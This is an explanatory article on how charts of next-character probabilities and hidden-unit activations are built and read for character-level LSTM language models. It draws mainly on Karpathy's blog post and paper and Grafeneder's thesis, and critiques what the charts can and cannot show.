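# Charts of next-character probabilities and hidden-unit activations in character-level language models

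## How a character-level model turns text into probabilities

A character-level language model is a neural network that reads text one character at a time and, after each character, assigns a probability to every character that could come next. After the letters "th" in an English text, most of the probability might go to "e" and almost none to "x". The network also has hidden units between its input and output, and it recomputes their numerical values at every character. A chart can show the probabilities and the value of a single hidden unit along the same text, so that readers can look for places where the two change together.

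The best-known charts of this kind are in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford. Karpathy coloured each character of a Wikipedia text by the value of one unit and printed the network's five most likely guesses for the next character underneath. In *Explainability of Neural Networks* (2019), Christina Grafeneder, a master's student at Hagenberg in Austria, turned the idea into an interactive chart, hoping that comparing units with predictions would explain why a model predicts what it does. If a unit's value jumps inside brackets and the probability of ")" rises at the same spot, the unit looks like the cause, but whether it is depends on how the network computes the two numbers.

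### From one character to a row of probabilities

A toy model that reads the string "if(a)" could have a vocabulary of just five characters, i, f, (, a and ). The network cannot calculate with letters, so each character is entered as a list of five numbers, with a 1 at that character's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The letter "i" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the opening bracket becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). This is called one-hot encoding, and it doesn't show which characters are related. "(" is as far from ")" as it is from "a", so the network can learn only from training to treat brackets as pairs.

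The simplest network for the job is a recurrent one, which carries its hidden units forward from character to character. The list of their values is the hidden state. It starts at zero, and each new character updates it:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the one-hot list for the character at position $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous character. The two $W$s are tables of weights learned in training and used unchanged at every position. The function tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Since $x_t$ has a single 1 in it, multiplying by $W_{xh}$ picks out one column of the table, so each character adds a fixed number to each unit's input before tanh. The rest of the new state comes from the old one, which depends on all the earlier characters.

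The correct next character can depend on earlier characters as well as the current one. In "if(a)", a closing bracket should follow the "a" because a bracket is open, which the model can't tell from the "a" alone. Karpathy makes the same point with the word "hello", where the first "l" should be followed by another "l" and the second by "o".

From the hidden state the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each character in the vocabulary:

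$$y_t = W_{hy}\,h_t$$

Each logit is a weighted sum of the units' values, which is what will later make it possible to work out how far one unit can move one probability. Suppose that after "if(a" the logits are 2 for ")", 1 for "a", 0 for "f" and for "i", and −1 for "(". (The numbers are invented.) The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

To get each character's probability, the model raises $e$, about 2.718, to the power of that character's logit, then divides the result by the total for all characters. For ")" this gives 7.39 out of 12.48, or 59%. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so the probability of ")" in a chart can fall even when its logit has not changed, because another character's logit went up.

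To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a character, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats. Karpathy's networks carry the hidden state from one step to the next. Grafeneder's models use a window of 20 characters instead, so the program adds each new character to the end and drops the oldest from the front.

The pick can be the likeliest character or a random draw according to the probabilities, and a setting named temperature slides between the two. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. For the toy scores above, that gives:

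| Next character | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ) | 2 | 85.1% | 59.2% | 39.0% |
| a | 1 | 11.5% | 21.8% | 23.6% |
| f | 0 | 1.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| i | 0 | 1.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| ( | −1 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 8.7% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the characters' probabilities but not their ranking. Low temperatures produce safe, repetitive text. With the temperature close to zero, Karpathy's model of Paul Graham's essays kept repeating "is that they were all the same thing that was a startup". High temperatures produce more varied text with more spelling mistakes. Grafeneder, who calls temperature "diversity", regards 0.5 as a sensible minimum. Her code applies the temperature only when it draws the next character. For the chart, it saves the model's probabilities at temperature 1, so the character in the text may come from a slightly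 different distribution than the one shown.

### The LSTM and its two states

The simple update above rewrites the whole hidden state at every character. Networks that use it are hard to train on long-range patterns because the signal used to adjust the weights tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through many characters. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this problem. Karpathy's and Grafeneder's charts both show LSTMs.

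An LSTM has a hidden state too, but it also keeps a cell state, a separate memory that it changes mostly by addition. At each character it computes the following (leaving out some constant terms, as most write-ups do):

$$i = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t)$$
$$f = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t)$$
$$o = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t)$$
$$g = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t)$$
$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$
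$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The $W$s and $U$s are again tables of weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first three lines compute the gates. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ to keep, and the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g$ to add. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the updated cell state passes into the hidden state $h_t$, which is all that later layers and the logits receive.

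One unit could keep track of the open bracket in "if(a)". At "(", its input gate and candidate value are both near 1, so the cell state goes to about 1. At "a", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate drops to near 0, so the cell state stays at about 1. At ")", the forget gate falls to near 0, clearing the cell state. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, call it a simple exercise to write down weights that do this for quotation marks. Whether training on real text produces such weights is an empirical question.

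Larger models stack two or three of these layers, and each layer's hidden state is the input to the next. In Karpathy and colleagues' models, only the top layer feeds the logits, so a unit in a lower layer can affect a probability only through the layers above it.

The "activation" of a unit in a chart can be either tanh of its cell state or its hidden state. The figure in the paper by Karpathy and colleagues colours text by tanh of the cell state, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The charts in Karpathy's blog post of the same year colour it by the hidden state. Grafeneder uses the software library Keract to extract the outputs of each layer, which for an LSTM layer are its hidden states.

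Both quantities lie between −1 and 1, but they can look very different. The bracket unit at the letter "a" has a cell state of 1, and tanh of that is 0.76, which appears as a strong colour. If the output gate is 0.1, the hidden state is 0.08, and a chart of the hidden state shows almost nothing. The network still stores the memory of the bracket, but that memory has almost no effect on the next character at that moment. No fixed correction turns one chart into the other, since Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate stayed consistently open or consistently shut over their test text. The hidden state is better for linking a unit to a prediction because it is the one that enters the logits, while the cell state is better for seeing what the network has stored.

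### Loss and accuracy

The weights start out random, and the training examples come from the text itself. "if(a)" contains four: after "i" comes "f", after "if" comes "(", and so on. For each example, training measures the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next character. In the toy example, the loss is 0.52 if ")" follows, 1.52 if "a" follows and 3.52 if "(" follows. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Karpathy illustrates one such adjustment with "hello". After "h", his untrained network scores the correct letter, "e", at 2.2 and the wrong letter "o" at 4.1, which softmax would turn into probabilities of 13% and 84%. After one small adjustment, the score for "e" might be 2.3. Training repeats this process many times.

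The standard measure of a model is its average loss on text it has never seen. A model that spread its probability evenly over 87 characters would have a loss of 4.47. Karpathy and colleagues' best LSTM trained on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* reached 1.08 on the held-out part of the novel. If that figure is in natural logarithms, as is usual, it corresponds to a probability of about 34% for the right character (a geometric average, which very poor guesses lower sharply). Their best LSTM on Linux kernel source code reached 0.84, which would be about 43%.

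Top-choice accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of positions at which the character the model rates most likely is the one that actually follows, so a correct guess at 30% counts the same as a correct guess at 99%. Grafeneder reports that the smaller of her two models trained on JavaScript code, after 15 passes through its training text, was right 75% of the time on that text and 44% of the time on test text. Its loss on validation text, also kept out of training, had been getting worse since the third pass. The model was overfitting, meaning that it had partly memorised its training text. A chart drawn over training text can therefore show much more confident predictions than the same model would make on new code.

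Karpathy and colleagues count a character as an error if the model gave it a probability below 50%, even if it was the model's top choice. Their error rates therefore do not equal 100% minus the accuracy.

### Why characters

Most language models today split text into tokens rather than characters. Tokens are frequent chunks of text that may be whole words or pieces of words. *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) shows how the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "The fat cat" into three tokens and "Pseudoscientists prevaricate habitually" into ten. Using tokens is a large practical advantage because the network does not have to learn what the words are. Karpathy's character-level network had to learn them from *War and Peace*. It produced jumbled letters after 100 training steps, could spell the most common short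 words after 500, and wrote mostly well-spelled text only by about 2,000.

Characters, though, make a network easier to inspect. The vocabulary is small enough to list every alternative the model had at a given point. In the study by Karpathy and colleagues, it was 87 characters for *War and Peace* and 101 for the Linux kernel. A character-level model also has a hidden state and a set of predictions at every character. A token such as " habit" gets only one of each for six characters, so a chart of it cannot show where within the word anything changed.

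Some characters are right or wrong in a way that anyone can check. A closing quotation mark or brace needs an opening one, and in the kernel code the opening brace may be tens or hundreds of characters back. The edition of *War and Peace* that Karpathy and colleagues used has a line break roughly every 70 characters, and a model probably has to keep some kind of count to predict it well. They picked their texts with such checks in mind. They rejected two standard datasets because both mix ordinary language with markup, and chose texts at opposite extremes of this mix instead: the novel, with 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and the kernel code, with 6.2 million characters of C. Grafeneder started with JavaScript because she wanted to understand how an LSTM closes brackets.

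Character-level modelling today is mostly byte-level modelling, where the vocabulary is the 256 possible values of a byte. (An English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three.) It remains a research topic outside the mainstream, where byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building tokens, is still the de facto standard according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). The main obstacle is the extra compute, since a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this compute by grouping bytes into patches, starting a new patch wherever a small byte-level model's prediction of the next byte becomes uncertain. They reported matching Meta's Llama 3 at up to 8 billion parameters for the same training compute. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End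 Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) had the network learn the boundaries itself, and their H-Net beat a token-based model given equal compute and data. Others convert existing token models, which *Bolmo* (2025) reports doing for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Results without any grouping are more mixed. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that plain byte models beat token models of the same size but lose to them at the same compute. On CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, however, their byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6%, against 76.4% for the token model. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a model with 27 billion parameters and kept most of its ability, but it now writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed.

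## How the charts are built

### Karpathy's coloured text

The figure in Karpathy's blog post has one column for each character of a Wikipedia text. The character is at the top, in a colour that shows the hidden state of one unit, from blue (near −1) to green (near +1). The model's five most likely next characters are below it, coloured by probability from white (unlikely) to dark red (very likely).

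The unit's value and the five probabilities in each column come from the network's hidden state just after it reads the character at the top. The probabilities are predictions for the next character, which heads the column to the right. For example, if "t" heads a column and its top prediction is "h", the head of the next column shows whether "h" followed.

Karpathy trained the model on the first 96 MB of a 100 MB Wikipedia file and took the figure's text from the held-out remainder. Runs of dark red mark places where the model was still almost certain of the next character, such as the start of a web address. He describes the unit in the figure as randomly chosen, but he chose the four he printed because he found them interesting, and he adds that many others are not.

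He also made a condensed version that leaves out the guesses and keeps only the coloured text. Each line takes one row instead of six, so far more text fits on a page, but readers can't compare the unit's activation with the model's predictions. The figure in the paper by Karpathy and colleagues uses this condensed form. Its colours run from red for low values to blue for high ones, whereas blue marks low values in the blog post.

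### Grafeneder's combined chart

Grafeneder replaced the columns with a graph whose horizontal axis is the text. The first 20 characters are the seed, which her program picks at random from the model's data, and the rest, usually 100 characters, are generated by the model. A viewer can choose up to four characters from the vocabulary, and the chart draws the probability of each as a line, measured on the left axis. The lines begin after the seed because the model makes no predictions for the seed itself.

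The viewer picks a layer and one of its units from a menu. The chart then shows the unit's activation at each character as a bar, green for positive and red for negative, on a right axis that runs from −1 to +1. Tooltips give the exact values. Two switches turn the probability lines and the activation bars on and off separately, so the viewer can compare the probabilities of ")" and "{" without the bars, or look at a unit on its own. In the conclusion, Grafeneder singles out these switches as very useful.

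A second view shows the network layer by layer, with circles for the units. Clicking a circle in an LSTM layer loads that unit into the chart and gives the circle an orange border. Layers that hold no memory also appear, but their circles are not clickable. Grafeneder found it hard to fit more than 100 units on a browser page, and her four models have roughly 500 to 1,800 units each.

Lines make probabilities much easier to read than shades of red do. The difference between 40% and 60% is a distance on an axis, and rises and falls are obvious. But the viewer has to know in advance which characters matter. Suppose the model gives both ")" and ";" a substantial probability at some point, but the viewer has selected only ")" and "(". The line for ")" dips, and the chart doesn't show that ";" is the alternative. Karpathy's list of guesses would have included ";" automatically.

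Showing only the top five guesses can also leave out a good deal of the probability. *Tiny Shakespeare RNN (Inspired by Karpathy)*, a course notebook, recreates Karpathy's figure for a small LSTM trained on Shakespeare. After an opening "T", the model's top five guesses are "h" at 44%, "o" at 18%, and "I", "H" and "E" at 5 to 7% each. These total about 80%, so the chart omits about a fifth of the probability.

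### From the model to the browser

Grafeneder built her models with Keras, a Python library for neural networks. At each step, her program gets the probabilities for the current 20-character window and samples the next character. It then runs Keract on the same window to collect the output of every layer, and saves everything as one record before moving the window along.

Each record has four fields. The thesis illustrates them with a window shortened to three characters:

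| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The window the model read | if( |
| y | The character the program drew next | t |
| act | The output of every unit, in every layer, at every position in the window | −0.0217 for one unit at "i" |
| pred | The probability of every character in the vocabulary | 0.2015 for a space |

The records go into a single file in JSON, a text format that JavaScript can load directly. The chart is a web page built with D3, a JavaScript library that ties graphical elements to data. D3 has no ready-made functions for drawing the layers of a neural network (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022, *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*), so developers have to write much of a chart like this from scratch. Grafeneder's code regroups the records by unit for the bars and by character for the lines. It creates every bar and line when the page opens and then only changes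 which ones are visible, so the page loads very slowly but responds quickly after that.

Grafeneder gives the file size as 200 to 500 MB for 100 generated characters from a model with three layers of 700 units. The file is this large because of the "act" field, which holds 4.2 million numbers for the LSTM layers alone (three layers of 700 units, at 20 positions, for 100 characters). Her program writes each number with about 18 decimal places on its own indented line, which takes around 50 bytes, so these layers should fill about 210 MB. The file seems to hold the outputs of the other layers as well, which would account for the rest.

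The chart shows very little of this data. It has room for one bar per unit per character, or 210,000 values. Storing only those values, rounded to three decimals, would take about 2 MB.

### One unit or many

If a chart shows one unit at a time, someone has to click through hundreds of them. Grafeneder did this, and she lists an automatic search among the improvements she would like to see. A heatmap avoids the clicking by showing all the units at once, with a row for each unit and a column for each character.

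Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016), in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, used a heatmap for an LSTM that generates handwriting instead of text. Its 500 rows are the network's cells, and each column is one short segment of a pen stroke. Clicking on a row colours the handwriting by that cell's activation, much as Karpathy coloured text. They then reordered the rows with t-SNE, which places cells with similar behaviour next to each other. Bands appeared, including one of about 60 cells that seem sensitive to the direction and curvature of the pen's path. They had expected such groups because they thought cells work together and a group would be more informative than any single cell. A heatmap can show these groups, which a chart of one unit can't, but it leaves little room for probabilities, and exact activations are hard to read from its shades.

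Carter and colleagues note that the sign of a cell is arbitrary. In an LSTM, reversing the signs of the weights that compute a unit's candidate value reverses the sign of its cell state and hidden state throughout the text. If the signs of the weights applied to the unit's output are reversed too, every prediction stays the same. So whether a unit goes to +0.9 or −0.9 inside brackets depends only on chance during training.

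A hidden state of −1 moves the logits as far as +1 does, in the opposite direction, and a unit contributes nothing only when its value is zero. Yet Grafeneder calls a unit "inactive" when its bar is near −1, and Karpathy calls a unit near −1 "not very excited". Bars show zero clearly because a bar at zero has no length. In Karpathy's colours, zero falls halfway between blue and green and looks like moderate activity. According to the comments in the Shakespeare notebook, zero should be white, which would solve the problem, but the code mixes equal amounts of blue and green and produces a dark teal.

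Grafeneder gives no reason for choosing red and green. These colours wrongly suggest "off" and "on", and people with the most common kinds of colour blindness have trouble telling them apart. This does little harm in her chart because negative bars also point downwards, but it would be serious in coloured text, where colour is the only cue. Blue and orange, with white at zero, would suit both designs. It would also help if everyone used the same colours. *RNN Text Lab*, a teaching applet with a heatmap, uses blue for "inhibited" and red for "excited", the reverse of the scale in the paper by Karpathy and colleagues.

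### The choice of text

Karpathy's figure shows text the model had to predict, while Grafeneder's chart shows text the model wrote.

In held-out text, the model sometimes gives a low probability to the character that actually comes next. These positions are good places to examine a hidden unit because the prediction differs from the text. They are rarer in text the model generates, since each character is sampled from the model's own probabilities, and rarer still at the temperatures Grafeneder tried, between 0.2 and 0.8.

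Low temperatures cause repetition. One model trained on a Harry Potter book got caught in loops such as "and the stairs and the stairs and". A unit whose activation rises at every "stairs" looks very consistent, although the passage is in effect a single example. Because each run produces new text, a viewer also can't compare two models on the same sentence or make sure that the text contains a pair of brackets that are far apart.

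Her seeds come from the same data as the training text, so an overfitted model may continue a seed with memorised text. A unit's behaviour in that continuation might not carry over to new text.

Generated text has one advantage over held-out text, which is that it includes the model's mistakes. Grafeneder's small JavaScript model sometimes opens a bracket and never closes it. In held-out text, the closing bracket would appear whether or not the model predicted it, so viewers would never see how the network behaves without it. It would be best to offer both kinds of text, along with a box where viewers can type their own.

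Generated text also forces a decision about temperature. Since Grafeneder's lines leave it out, a line for ")" in the earlier toy example would stand at 59% even though, at temperature 0.5, the program picks ")" 85% of the time. For linking a unit to a prediction, this is the better choice. The 59% is what the network itself computed, and lines from runs at different temperatures remain comparable. A viewer who wants to know how lucky a particular draw was needs the 85%. This figure is easy to recover, because applying a temperature $T$ is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one:

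$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Grafeneder's file has the full set of probabilities for this, but its records do not include the temperature, so the viewer would have to get it from elsewhere.

### Before or after the character

The bar above a character can show the unit's value after the network has read that character, as in Karpathy's figure, or its value one step earlier, when the network was still predicting the character. A reader who confuses the two can draw the opposite conclusion from the chart.

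In *Visualizing RNNs*, Varty animates a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units and predicts the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The network should predict 1 after the first 1 of each pair and 0 after the second. As with the two "l"s in "hello", it can distinguish them only by its hidden state. One of the units has the value 0.72 after the first 1 and −0.76 after the second.

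In a bar chart of that unit, the bar above the second 1 is −0.76 if each bar shows the state after the model reads the character below it. If each bar shows the state used to predict that character, the bar above the second 1 is 0.72, and −0.76 appears above the 0 that follows.

The after-reading chart shows that the unit distinguishes the first 1 from the second, and the before-reading chart shows that it is high when the second 1 is coming and low when the 0 is coming. But a viewer who mistakes the after-reading chart for a before-reading chart will see −0.76 above a 1 and conclude that the unit goes down when the network expects a 1, which is the opposite of what it does.

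Only a hidden unit's activation from before the model reads a character can have contributed to that character's predicted probability. The activation afterwards depends on the character, so a unit's activation might rise after every "s" simply because "s" was the input.

In a chart of generated text, a unit that only reacts to "s" as an input can look like one that causes the model to predict "s". The program samples "s" mostly where its probability is high. So if the bars show the unit's activation after reading each character, and the line shows the probability of "s" just before the program sampled that character, the two will tend to rise together even if the unit has no influence on that probability. A viewer can check by finding places where "s" was likely but the program sampled another character. If the unit only reacts to "s" as an input, its activation will not rise there.

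Grafeneder's thesis is unclear about which value the bars show. One caption describes a unit as active "when" a newline is predicted, while another describes a unit as inactive "after" a newline is predicted. The code that saves the data collects the activations from the same window that produced the prediction, before the new character is added to it. If the chart places each record above its y character, the bars show the state that helped to predict that character, and they line up correctly with the probabilities. But the thesis only names the function that picks the values for the bars, getActivationValues, and its code was on a DVD that came with the thesis.

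For each unit, the same function has to use a value from one of 20 positions. In the sample record for "if(", one unit has the values −0.022 at "i", 0.002 at "f" and −0.027 at "(", but the chart has space for only one bar. The last position is the obvious choice because the network has processed the whole window by then, whereas at the first position it has processed only one character, 20 places back. The thesis doesn't state which position the chart uses.

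A network that carries its state forward has one hidden state per character. Keras, however, resets an LSTM's state to zero at every new window by default, and Grafeneder's printed code keeps that default. A character enters at the end of the window and moves one place towards the front with each step. At each place, fewer characters come before it, so the unit's value there can change. A single character in the middle of the text therefore has 20 separate activations for the same unit. The reset also prevents any unit in these models from keeping track of anything for more than 20 characters.

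The output layer in Grafeneder's networks also uses all 20 positions, whereas the logits in Karpathy's networks depend only on the latest hidden state. Grafeneder's "flatten" layer joins the top LSTM layer's outputs at all 20 positions into one list, and each logit is a weighted sum over that list. The small JavaScript model has 246 units in its top layer, so its list has 4,920 numbers, 20 from each unit. A bar for a top-layer unit therefore represents only one of the 20 values through which the unit affects a probability, even if the chart shows the last position.

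Errors in how a program feeds text to the network are just as hard to spot in a finished chart. The Shakespeare notebook contains one in the code that draws its version of Karpathy's figure. The code carries the hidden state forward from character to character, so it should feed in only the new character at each step, but it feeds in the whole phrase so far. By the time the chart reaches the "e" of "The", the network has processed "TThThe". By the end of the 14-character phrase "The orchard is", it has processed 105 characters.

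The chart looks normal, with sensible guesses under every letter. Another function in the same notebook calculates the probabilities correctly by starting from an empty state and feeding in the phrase once. Comparing the two outputs for one phrase would have revealed the mistake.

### Demonstrations in the browser

Unlike Grafeneder's chart, *RNN Text Lab* doesn't need an already trained model or an exported file. A visitor pastes in some text or picks a preset, and the page trains a character-level LSTM in the browser while plotting the loss. The network then generates text at a temperature the visitor can set, and a heatmap shows the activations of its hidden units, one row per unit and one column per generated character. The page also lists the three most active units. It doesn't show next-character probabilities, so a visitor can see that a unit's activation changes but not whether any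 prediction changes with it.

Other demonstrations show more of the predictions but use networks trained beforehand:

| | Training | Text on display | Activations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RNN Text Lab* | In the browser | The model's own | Heatmap of units | None |
| Carter and colleagues | Beforehand | The model's own and the visitor's handwriting | Heatmap of 500 cells, or one cell as colour | Up to 50 possible continuations |
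| Varty | Beforehand | Fixed sequences of 1s and 0s | All three units, as numbers | Probabilities of 1 and 0 |
| Grafeneder | Beforehand | The model's own | One unit, as bars | Up to four characters, as lines |

At each point in a piece of handwriting, Carter and colleagues draw some 50 strokes that the model might have made next. The strokes are green where they veer right of the actual stroke and orange where they veer left. Where they bunch together, the prediction is fairly certain, and where they split into two bundles, the model could write either of two letters, such as "a" or "g". The page can draw these strokes for a visitor's handwriting as well as for the model's own. Visitors can also write something new and see how all 500 cells respond.

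To make this possible, the page runs the network itself rather than loading saved activations. Carter and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 bits each to keep the file small. The same approach would suit Grafeneder's chart. A model with three layers of 700 units and a vocabulary of 100 characters has roughly 11.5 million weights, or about 12 MB at 8 bits each. That is a small fraction of the size of the file she needed for 100 characters of text, and viewers could test the model on any text.

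Training in the browser also lets people watch units change as the network learns, which Grafeneder suggests as future work. But the results depend heavily on how long the network trains, and someone who stops *RNN Text Lab* early may be looking for meaningful units before the network has learned to spell. In the Shakespeare notebook, for example, which trains a single layer of 128 units outside the browser, the training loss starts at 4.19 and falls to 2.45 after 50 batches of text, when the output is still mostly invented words such as "shofrshen". The loss is 1.53 after 1,000 batches and 1.39 after 3,000, by which point the model writes lines laid out like a play, with many real words and plenty of invented ones.

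## What people have read off the charts

People mostly use these charts to look for readable units, which are units whose activation follows a pattern that a person can name, such as "inside quotation marks". The best-known examples come from Karpathy and colleagues, who believed that nobody had yet demonstrated such units in a network trained on real text. People had some reason to doubt that these units existed, since training changes the weights in small steps from a random start and might never reach weights that produce them.

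### Quotes, brackets and line lengths

Karpathy and colleagues found several readable units in their best models of *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel. One is a line-length counter. Its value is high at the start of a line, falls a little with every character, and jumps back up at the next line break. Other units switch on inside quotation marks, the brackets after an "if", or comments and strings. Another rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

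An LSTM can do this with very simple means. For a counter, a line break could set the cell state to 1, and a forget gate of 0.97 could then shrink it by 3% at every character. The cell state would be 0.34 after 35 characters and 0.12 after 70, which is about where the novel's lines end. (These numbers only illustrate how a counter could work. The paper doesn't analyse how the real unit counts.)

The quotation-mark unit is the most surprising of these because in one example it stays on through about 230 characters, although the training method could only link events up to 100 characters apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every position. With a forget gate of 0.997, a cell would keep 76% of its value over 90 characters and 50% over 230.

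These pictures show the cell state, so they are good evidence that the network stores whether a quotation is open, but not that this information affects its predictions. The evidence for that effect comes from a separate comparison with models that count short character sequences, which are worse at predicting line breaks and closing brackets. The paper gives no count of the readable units, but a few clear examples are enough to support its claim, which is only that such units exist.

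*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a newer, token-based kind of language model tracks line length. Attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, use the lengths of the tokens to estimate the number of characters in the line so far, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

### Four models to search

Grafeneder trained four models and searched each of them for patterns with her chart:

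| Training text | Characters | LSTM layers and units | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, small | 170,000 | 2 × 246 | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| JavaScript, large | over 3 million | 3 × 600 | 74% | 46% | not stated |
| A Harry Potter novel | about 1 million | 3 × 546 | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| LaTeX code | about 200,000 | 2 × 300 | 83% | 66% | 62% |

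LaTeX is a markup language for typesetting that uses many curly brackets and commands that start with a backslash. She added it after finding that code is easier to analyse than a novel, which has less syntax to check.

Only the Harry Potter model does about as well on new text as on its training text, so patterns in its charts are more likely to hold for new text than patterns in the charts of the three overfitted models.

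Her patterns fall into three groups, depending on whether she compared two probabilities, a unit with a probability, or a unit with the text. The three groups support quite different conclusions.

### Comparing probabilities

In the small JavaScript model, the probability of "{" rises after a ")". The probability of ")" rises right after a "(", and if the model doesn't close the bracket there, the probability stays low until the end of the next word. An opening square bracket also becomes likely only at the end of a word. In the large JavaScript model, the probability of ")" likewise rises at the end of a word and falls when the next word starts. In the LaTeX model, the probability of "}" rises slightly after "boldsymbol{", and the model closes the bracket once the word inside it is finished.

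These charts show that the models have learned some conventions of code. They don't plot hidden-unit activations, so they show nothing about hidden units. The caption of one chart states that a "neuron predicts closing brackets after a word ends", but Grafeneder's description of the chart mentions only the probability of ")".

Most of these patterns don't require much memory either. In JavaScript, ") {" is very common, and so is "()", which calls a function with no input. A simple table of how often each character follows another would reproduce both.

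The way the program generates text is another partial explanation for the rise at word ends. A word ends when the program draws a non-letter, which mostly happens where non-letters have high probabilities. If ")" is often one of the likely non-letters, its line will tend to be higher at word ends than inside words, even if its probability doesn't depend on whether a bracket is open.

Comparing word ends inside an open bracket with word ends outside one would be more informative. If ")" is much more likely inside, the model distinguishes the two situations. Grafeneder doesn't report this comparison, but readers could make it from her chart because the brackets are visible in the text.

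### Comparing a unit with a probability

In the small JavaScript model, unit 72 in the first layer rises with the probability of "s", and unit 87 does the same with "t". When a line break is likely, one unit in the large JavaScript model is high and another drops to nearly −1. During runs of spaces, one unit in that model rises and one falls. In the Harry Potter model, unit 218 rises with the probability of a line break. The LaTeX model has a unit for the backslash, another for "s", and two for the tab character. The captions describe the tab units as opposites, but the main text describes both as going down.

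Grafeneder is unsure what these matches mean. She writes that unit 87 "listens to the prediction of a single character or even causes" it. These are opposite directions of influence, and the first is impossible if taken literally, because the network computes the probabilities last at each step and never receives them as input. It receives only the character that the program drew, so a unit can react to a "t" in the text but not to a high probability of "t". Her statement that the probability of a backslash directly influences a unit in the LaTeX model has the same problem.

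That still leaves several explanations for a good match:

- The unit helps to raise the probability.
- The unit reacts to the character after the program has drawn it, which happens mostly where its probability was high.
- The unit and the probability both depend on something earlier in the text. In JavaScript, for example, a line break often follows a semicolon. A unit that reacts to semicolons could rise just as a line break becomes likely, while other units do all the work of predicting it.
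- The match is an accident, which is a real risk when someone looks through hundreds of units on a short text.

The timing of the bars would help to distinguish the first two, but the thesis describes it inconsistently. In the caption, the activation of unit 193, the LaTeX model's "s" unit, rises after the "s", but in the main text it rises when the "s" is predicted. Grafeneder concludes that the unit probably causes either the "s" or the character after it, and the chart is consistent with both.

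Unit 72 is also in the first of two layers and can affect the output only through the second, so Grafeneder's suggestion that it may be "directly connected" to the prediction cannot be literally true.

A unit's sign is arbitrary, which helps explain the pairs of opposite units. A unit that falls at every line break matches line breaks as well as one that rises. Grafeneder takes the two space units as proof that units can specialise in a character and can also be "uninterested" in one. But if the falling space unit goes close to −1, as one of her line-break units does, it is responding strongly to spaces.

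Runs of spaces also make a match look better supported than it is, since eight matching bars over an eight-space indentation amount to one example. A fairer measure is how many separate runs the unit matched out of all runs, including those where it failed to respond.

### Comparing a unit with the text

Some units seem to follow whole words or parts of words. The large JavaScript model has a unit that is active throughout "valid". In the Harry Potter model, one unit goes above 0.5 during "know", and another is active within words and drops at spaces. Unit 43 in the same model is high at the "a" in "Harry" but not at every "a". The LaTeX model has a unit that is active only during "State", and several that are active during "symbol". One of these is low during "bold" and high during "symbol" in the command "\boldsymbol".

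A chart like this shows where the unit's activation was high or low in the displayed text. Naming the pattern makes a broader claim, because the name also covers text outside the chart. Several names usually fit the same bars, and they imply different activations for other words.

If the activation of the unit for "valid" is already high at the "v", the unit can't be responding to the word "valid", because the network has read only the "v" and what came before it. The next letters could still make "value" or "var". Either the unit responds to something before the word, or it should also rise at the start of other words that begin with "v".

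For "\boldsymbol", a unit that is low for the first few letters after a backslash and high after that would produce the same bars as a unit for "symbol". Another long command, such as "\displaystyle", would distinguish the two, because only the unit that tracks distance from the backslash should rise partway through it.

Grafeneder thinks that the "Harry" unit is probably responsible for predicting an "a" after an "H". She didn't select a character for this chart, so it has no probability line to support her reading. Other words in the book could test it. If the unit responds to "Ha", it should also be high at the "a" in "Hagrid". If it rises after any capital "H", it should also rise in "Hermione", where the next letter is "e". And if it helps to predict "a", the probability of "a" should be higher where the unit is high than in similar places where it is low.

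There are also few examples. The "State" chart has two bursts of green bars, one for each time the word appears. In LaTeX, "\State" begins a line of pseudocode, so the word probably has similar surroundings both times. From these two examples, a reader can't tell whether the unit responds to the word or to the start of a line.

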